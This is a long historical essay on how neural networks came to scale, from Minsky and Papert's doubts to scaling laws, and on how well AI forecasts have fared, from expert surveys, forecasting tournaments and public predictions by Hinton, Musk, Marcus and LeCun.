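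The 1986 demonstrations were tiny. One network needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or. Another, with four inputs and four hidden units, needed 45,200 to learn parity, seeing each of the 16 possible inputs 2,825 times. Minsky and Papert said nobody could tell whether that was a good or bad result without knowing why it took so many. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, Papert (1988) warned that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", since no analysis showed that the networks would still perform at realistic size. He believed that they "scale very badly".

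Handwritten digits were an early test. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network with 9,760 adjustable weights on digits from American envelopes, and it misread 5% of the test digits. By 1998 they had a network with 60,000 weights that misread about 1% of a different test set, and a commercial system based on this work was reading several million cheques a day. This was a practical success, but digits are small, simple pictures.

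The photographs in the ImageNet competition were much harder to classify than digits. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as the 1998 digit reader had. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods. By then it was hard to maintain that success on small problems would not carry over to larger ones.

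Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of size directly in 2020. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that, given enough data and computing power, the error followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. The formula gives L = 2.83 for 100 million weights and 2.38 for a billion, so the typical probability of the correct fragment, e⁻ᴸ, rises from about 5.9% to 9.3%.

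If getting stuck or interference between tasks had worsened as networks grew, the curve should have flattened or turned upward, and it did neither over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. But the improvement was slow. Under the law, ten times as many weights cut L by only 16%, and halving L would take about 9,000 times as many. Anyone who meant by "scale badly" that progress would require far larger networks had a point. The law is only a fit to measurements, and it cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and so L cannot fall to zero.

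Developers still train the frontier models of 2026 by gradient descent on samples of data. A single model can translate, write software that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had not managed to. Minsky wrote that systems built on weighted sums would "tend to become unable to do reasoning", because a sum does not show which numbers went into it. That forecast was wrong, although the models do much of their reasoning by writing out steps and running programs.

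Another passage in Minsky's report helps explain the success. Discussing why worst-case mathematics is a poor guide to practice, he observed that the functions people find interesting "seem always to be composed in simple ways, from simpler functions". Although Minsky did not draw this conclusion, networks with many layers suit such functions well because they build complicated functions out of simpler ones.

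### What Minsky and Papert got right

In the foreword to a reissue of the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert had understood that network research lacked in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably still lacks. He finds this more interesting than whether the book killed a field, which he considers the wrong question.

Parity is the best example. In 1988 Minsky and Papert suspected that it would become intractable for gradient descent as the number of inputs grew, because it is uncorrelated with any function of fewer inputs. Later mathematics supports them. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of some subset of n input bits, and the network has to learn which subset. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a step toward one doesn't bring the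 network closer to any of the others.

The part of the slope that depends on the correct subset is therefore tiny. For a typical subset, the square of that part is about 1/2ⁿ of the squared noise from a single example. Averaging over m examples divides the squared noise by m, so it takes about 2ⁿ examples for the signal to exceed the noise. That is about a billion examples for 30 bits and 10³⁰ for 100 bits. An ordinary program that treats each example as an equation can find the subset from little more than n examples, as long as none contains an error. On this problem, sampling noise hides the signal, as Minsky and Papert feared.

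How hard parity is to learn depends on how the problem is presented. If the training examples also show the running answer after each bit, every step is only an exclusive-or of two bits, and a network can learn it. Parity is also unusual because changing any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer, whereas a photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat after one pixel changes.

Minsky and Papert were less convincing about connectedness when they wrote in 1988 that multilayer networks would be "no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons". That may be fair for small networks with few layers, but a deep network can recognize connectedness. The first layer picks out one lit point, and each later layer spreads the activity to any lit neighbours. After 400 such layers, more than enough for the Mark I's retina, the figure is connected if every lit point is active. Simple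 threshold units can do all of this, although that does not show that training would find the right weights.

Minsky and Papert's doubts about uniform networks also have some merit. In the 1988 prologue they argued that the brain owes its powers to many specialised networks with particular connections between them. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 was far from uniform. Its units took input from small patches of the picture, and units in different places shared the same weights, so it could recognise a stroke anywhere. It had more than 64,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights. Rosenblatt's machine could not transfer what it learned from one place to another in this way. Since then, designs have become more uniform. GPT-3 has 96 layers with the same internal design, and none is reserved for grammar or arithmetic. Structure has mattered a great deal, but it has been much more general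 than the kind Minsky and Papert had in mind.

The 1988 conjecture about scaling can also be defended because it exempted problems of "low order", for which small local units are enough. Digit recognition may well be such a problem. In LeCun's 1998 comparison, a method that adds up weighted products of at most four pixel values misread only 1.1% of the digits. This method is roughly a perceptron of order four, and it did almost as well as the multilayer network. The digit readers were therefore weaker evidence against the conjecture than they seemed.

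Writing software does not look like a low-order problem, since a single missing bracket can stop a program from running. But a language model writes one fragment at a time, and a defender of the 1988 predictions could say that each fragment is a low-order problem. Order may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. Parity has the highest order possible, yet one hidden layer of threshold units can compute it, and Minsky and Papert had already described such machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). Unless someone can measure a task's order before a network learns it, and show that order makes learning hard, a defender can explain away any success by calling the task low-order.

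### Papert's case against universal mechanisms

Papert's essay also objects to the search for one mechanism behind all intelligence, and this objection does not depend on whether networks scale. Allen Newell hoped to express all knowledge as rules in one kind of program, while the connectionists hoped to find universal mechanisms in networks. Papert thought both were making a category error. He argued that a mechanism common to chess and falling in love would not explain how they differ, just as learning how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes.

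Papert wanted researchers to ask which tasks a network is good for, and why. Learning exclusive-or can be seen as learning two tasks in one network, answering yes when only the first input is on and answering yes when only the second is on. Each task is much easier to learn alone than both are together. He recalled a theorem from *Perceptrons* showing that, in some cases, combining tasks can multiply their difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. He thought researchers should assume that new networks may have the same problem until someone proves otherwise.

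This was good advice about method, and the analysis of parity is the kind of work it called for. It was less accurate as a forecast. Papert expected neither camp to win for good and thought the field would turn away from universal mechanisms, but researchers have since used much the same network design for text, images and sound. He also argued that powerful computers mattered to the revival mainly as a cultural symbol, because the famous demonstrations could have run in 1970. He was right about the demonstrations, but the 2012 image network took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, and no 1970 computer could have trained it.

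### What the connectionists promised

The connectionists had little evidence for their optimism. Rumelhart and his colleagues had tested only small networks when they called local minima "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks", though the claim turned out to be broadly true of much larger ones. The most famous early connectionist application was NETtalk, a network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to pronounce English text. After about 12 hours of training, it was 95% accurate on the words it had practised and 78% accurate on a new passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, was still better, but it had taken years to develop, while NETtalk had taken a summer.

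In July 1988 about 2,200 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego. Minsky opened his talk there with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." Jasper Lupo, a manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA), reportedly told the conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA was considering a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, but eventually approved $33 million over 28 months.

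DARPA's deputy director of research, Craig Fields, was more careful and called the programme a gamble. He said it rested on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks had done little on small ones, and that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". The belief was correct, but the 28-month programme ended long before anyone could build networks large enough to confirm it.

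## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments show?

People remember the Navy's claim about a conscious machine and Jasper Lupo's comparison with the atom bomb because both were extravagant, so a history built from quotations leans towards the extremes. In a survey, many people answer the same question, including those with unremarkable views. In a forecasting tournament, participants give numbers that anyone can later compare with the outcome. Respondents to the older surveys estimated when machines would match humans by any method, so their answers test expectations of neural networks only indirectly. The tournaments held since 2021 test those expectations more directly, because many of their questions are about language models' scores.

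### A poll from 1972 and a quotation from 1970

The earliest known survey of expert opinion on human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, though it is unclear whether he ran the poll. According to the *Michie Survey* page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the participants were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that 27% of them expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer.

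The 27% were wrong by 1992 and the 32% by 2022, so most participants were too optimistic. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that they were not wildly so, since their median answer was fifty years, about as distant as the median answers in more recent surveys. The form seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose fifty years may have meant thirty-five, and nobody seems to have asked participants how confident they were.

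The most famous forecast of the period, a much bolder one, comes from a November 1970 Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, the robot that the SRI group built after giving up on neural networks. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although Raphael said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

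Muehlhauser, who collected this evidence, did not find a copy of the rebuttal, but the reporter was so careless that the forecast of three to eight years is weak evidence of what Minsky believed. Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a milder claim that was also wrong.

Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was an exception. In 1963 he called research on networks of artificial neurons important in the long run, but did not expect "spectacular results" within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. Backpropagation caught on 23 years later. His forecast was one of the better early ones about neural networks, but it is far less famous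 than the one in Life.

### Collections of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. The years varied widely, and two experts could easily differ by fifty years. The only visible pattern was a preference for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

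They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has no column showing who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were the rows marked "expert authority", a label for the prediction method that seems to mean relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Some people, including the statistician I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. The "experts" also included a magazine journalist, Darrach. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

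Armstrong then sorted the data by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of the predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the results don't support the claim that experts and amateurs make similar predictions.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, without duplicates, survey averages and entries about something other than general AI. It contains 65 predictions. The median prediction puts human-level AI 30 years away, and all six predictions made before 1980 put it closer than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64, so the founders' optimism was probably more than luck. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. This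 is weak support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the distance to shrink.

AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. This may be because people who expect early dates are more likely to volunteer a forecast.

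Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the collection came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The search found only three individual predictions for the years from 1971 to 1992. The collection therefore cannot show what the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s expected of them, and it is weak evidence for any general law about AI forecasts.

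### The large surveys of machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, also led a series of much larger surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, where most work by then used neural networks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first, from 2016. In each round, some participants predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others answered the same question about every occupation.

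| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years over about sixteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey had more participants from more conferences, but the newcomers held similar opinions, so the shift probably reflected a real change of opinion.

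The columns for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet the two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Some participants estimated the number of years until a given probability, such as 50%, was reached, and others estimated the probability for a given number of years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate.

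Each date in the table is the year in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so the dates are not the answer of a typical respondent. Suppose half the respondents were certain that AI would arrive in 10 years and the other half were certain it would take 100. The average would be 50% for the 90 years in between, and a small change in method could move the reported date by decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

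*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034. It compares this with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but Grace's own 2018 report on that survey gave the date as 2049. Opinion had clearly moved towards an earlier date by 2019, by 25 years if the 2016 figure is 2059 or 15 years if it is 2049.

The forecast dates for human-level AI cannot be checked yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. They expected AI to take about 34 years to win the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the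 2024 problems, for which the best human score was 90.

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected too much of AI on other tasks. They expected it to outplay the best people at the video game Angry Birds within three years, but good human players were still beating the best programs after that. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in a little under six years, but no robot could do that by 2022. When the later surveys repeated 18 of the 2016 milestones, the expected dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Part of the reason may be that Grace and colleagues kept every milestone on the list, including any that AI had already reached, and still asked about them in a way that invited a future date.

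In 2023 the researchers surveyed gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) lists the six tasks expected to take longer, including wiring a new house (17 years), writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years), proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar reward.

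The forecasts for mathematics were the least accurate. In a further survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecast was less than two years old and was off by more than a quarter of a century. It was also further off than the 2023 estimate, which works out at 2050.

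### Tournaments on benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be a year later. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other two tested whether a network could name the action in a short video and whether it could classify small pictures that someone had subtly altered to fool it.

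| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasts were far too low on MATH, clearly too low on MMLU, close on videos and too high on altered pictures. Steinhardt had been surprised by how optimistic the forecasters were about MATH, where they expected a score of about 52% by 2025. Networks came within two percentage points of that score three years early.

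The MATH result also shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the question's closing date. The best published result was still 6.9% until late June 2022, when Google presented a language model called Minerva. If the question had closed a month earlier, the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. That one model made this difference is a reason not to read too much into a single question, even when the forecasts miss by a lot.

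The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, ran a larger tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a later project, says that most superforecasters earned the title in an earlier series of geopolitical tournaments, and that superforecasters kept their advantage for several years.

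That record did not carry over to AI. The participants had to estimate how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster gave it 2.3% and the median expert on AI 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025, with five of the six problems solved. (How such systems work is a matter for a later section.)

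One such miss is weak evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that superforecasters and experts also underestimated progress on the other AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the scores that models reached by mid-2025 probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The experts were closer on all three, but they also put each outcome below 50%.

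These misses are correlated, because a general improvement in language models raises scores on all such tests at once. Someone who underestimates that improvement will be wrong about every test. Four misses in the same direction are therefore stronger evidence than one, but much less than four times as strong.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Institute launched LEAP, a standing panel that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Several of the panel's forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time.

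When the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what the best model's would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, a model passed three hours in April. All three groups had expected roughly one doubling by December, and it came more than half a year early.

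By then the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. Asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The panel also underestimated how much AI revenue and use would grow. Its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd counts that forecast as correct.

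Panellists estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" progress from three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any software engineer. The average estimate was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true, and the Institute changed its wording after a reader objected.

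### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group predicted benchmark results more accurately in an online survey about the coming year, held in December 2024. The several hundred respondents, many of them involved in AI safety, were not typical. Half expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that their median forecasts were mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

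Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who took part, was too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after Cotra answered. Cotra's revenue forecast was much too low. Cotra expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion during 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The starting figure may have been too low, in which case the error in the growth rate was smaller.

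For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, by the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was bolder than most of the panel's.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon (Cotra) | 24 hours | up to 27 hours in November |
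| Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra) | 169 | 174 in November |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 94% in September |

Cotra's forecast of the time horizon was close. Cotra had given a 60% chance to a range of 15 to about 40 hours, and METR measured 27 hours. But METR used a newer and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks to measure horizons this long but had not tried to adjust the forecast for them. By early March, Cotra already thought the forecast looked too low on the old tasks.

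The index is easier to compare. It stood at 154 when Cotra made the forecast and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast of 169 extended that trend by a year. The index then rose by 20 points in less than eleven months. Extending the trend missed the acceleration, but it was much more accurate than Todd's guess about FrontierMath, where the best score had already passed 32% by the end of 2025.

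Some forecasts have been too high in these years. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. By the project's own later estimate, events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its revenue forecast was too low, however. The scenario has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for revenue, $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026, may have been too high. Todd also finds the heads of AI companies too optimistic, though only by a factor of up to three. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

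Benchmarks and revenue are easy to count but leave out much of what people want from AI, so Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks for 2026, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. Cotra gave each easier task about an 80% chance and each harder one about 20%, and checked the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Models had finished a Pokémon game without special training, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. A simple visual novel was probably within reach, and a coherent four-minute video seemed likely by December. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish. Of the harder tasks, Cotra counted only one as achieved, and only "in spirit". AI had proved results good enough for a top mathematics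 journal, but it was doubtful that AI could write the paper. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and party planning and video about on schedule. The stated probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. Someone who gives five tasks an 80% chance and five others a 20% chance should expect four of the first set and one of the second to be achieved by the deadline. In August, with four and a half months left, the results were on track to match that almost exactly.

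## How have individual predictions and bets turned out?

Surveys and tournaments leave out most of the reasons behind a forecast. People who make predictions under their own names usually give some of their reasons, and a few bet money on them. These predictions can be right about the direction of events but wrong about the date, or wrong about both. They can also be worded so loosely that they come true in one sense and fail in another, as happened with the most famous forecast of the past decade.

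### Hinton on radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," according to The New Republic (2024). He argued that a network would have broader experience than a doctor, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Gans, an economist who was in the room, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage objected.

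Even the longer deadline has now arrived, and there are more radiologists than before. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that their number in the United States grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 short of the technologists who take the images.

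AI is nevertheless common in radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 (Knowable Magazine, 2026). Some draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and others interpret certain images at least as well as a radiologist. In 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, a network called CheXNet was better than a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. But most of these programs answer a single question about a single type of image. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that the programs' accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

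Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and that supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching took up much of the rest. If AI took over all the reading, the remaining work would need 64% as many radiologists at 2018 caseloads. But caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the other work grew at the same rate, hospitals would still need about 80% as many radiologists as in 2018 (0.64 × 1.25). The true figure may be lower, since radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their day on images than hospital staff do.

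Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said AI could replace many radiologists now, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a program that drafts reports on chest X-rays, but Hall (2026) notes that a radiologist must still approve each report. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how well networks can read scans.

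In May 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is fair for his claim about images, which came true early for some diseases but has not yet come true for the full range of scans. His advice to stop training radiologists was still bad. Becoming a radiologist takes ten or eleven years after college, so someone who started medical school in 2016 would be finishing about now, during a shortage.

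AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that deep learning would outperform radiologists, then marks the forecast as missed because the radiology workforce grew. That is the right verdict on his advice to stop training radiologists, but workforce growth doesn't test his claim about performance.

### Musk on robotaxis and superintelligence

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". He argued that the cars Tesla was already selling had all the hardware they needed and were collecting the driving data to train its networks, and that a software update could then turn them into taxis overnight.

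Tesla had no robotaxis operating at the end of 2020. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that it still had none in June 2022. Tesla opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo had offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix, Arizona, since October 2020, using laser sensors and detailed maps that Musk considered unnecessary. Musk was right that driverless taxis were coming, but his date for Tesla's was years too early.

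Musk made an even broader forecast in 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." In *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of such claims, Taylor judges it mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. Musk didn't define "smarter" in that sentence. By the end of 2025, models could recall more facts than any person and had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, but they still failed at many things that ordinary adults can do.

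In 2025 Musk postponed the date and defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The deadline for this version is the end of December 2026, and it is much easier to refute, since it fails if even one person still beats every AI at one mental task. The card game Slay the Spire was such a task in August. Planned Obsolescence describes a project whose agents, even with software tailored to the game, won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. A top human player would do far better.

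In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the more specific forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor counts this as false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor way to measure who did the programming. Most of the forecasts about 2025 in the review were too optimistic, but here too, optimists were probably more likely to offer forecasts.

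### A Millennium Prize problem in 2025

In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that "an o-series model" would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The o-series was OpenAI's first line of reasoning models. Taylor quotes no argument for the number and marks the forecast false.

The prediction was wrong by less than a year. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks and that the proof assistant Lean checked it.

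McLau got the date wrong and tied the forecast to one family of models, so it would have failed even if another company's model had succeeded in time. The usual penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 0.6², or 0.36, for a 60% forecast of something that did not happen. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. McLau's score is poor but not terrible, and the surveyed researchers who expected such a result around 2054 were much further off.

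### Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Sceptics are harder to grade than optimists because they usually describe what a method lacks and give no date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of deep learning, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018. It listed ten concerns, including that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to handle nested structures, and gave answers that people could not fully trust. Marcus concluded that AI would need other techniques alongside deep learning to reach general intelligence, but he did not want to abandon deep learning and described it as one tool among many.

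Some of these concerns still apply. Networks need far more text than a child hears, and they still produce confident falsehoods. The concern about transfer looks much weaker now, since one language model can translate, program and answer legal questions without separate training for each. The conclusion that general intelligence will come only if another method is added can't be settled while people disagree about whether general intelligence has arrived and whether today's models already include that method.

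Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, argued that enlarging neural networks might already be bringing diminishing returns. Many people remember only the title, which sounds like a forecast that AI would stop improving. Marcus pointed out that scaling laws are observations that need not hold forever, and that they measure how well a network predicts words, not how well it understands them. He was optimistic about systems that combine networks with symbols, partly because he thought networks alone could not handle variables properly. Part of his evidence was a 2021 competition in the video game NetHack, in which symbolic programs clearly beat neural networks.

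The claim about diminishing returns got the direction wrong. Less than four months later, Minerva made its large gain on MATH, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was better than its predecessor at almost everything. Both relied heavily on scale, although Minerva also benefited from extra training on mathematical text.

In the other half of the essay, Marcus predicted that hybrids would do well, and progress in AI as a whole does not refute this. A network that writes proofs for Lean to check is a hybrid by some definitions. Marcus was also right about radiology. He opened the essay with Hinton's 2016 forecast and observed that no radiologist had yet lost a job to a network.

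### LeCun on what text cannot teach

Yann LeCun, who built the digit readers at Bell Laboratories and was by then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a much more testable example in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed no text in the world explains this, because it is too obvious to write down. He thought people acquire most such knowledge by watching the world, long before they can read.

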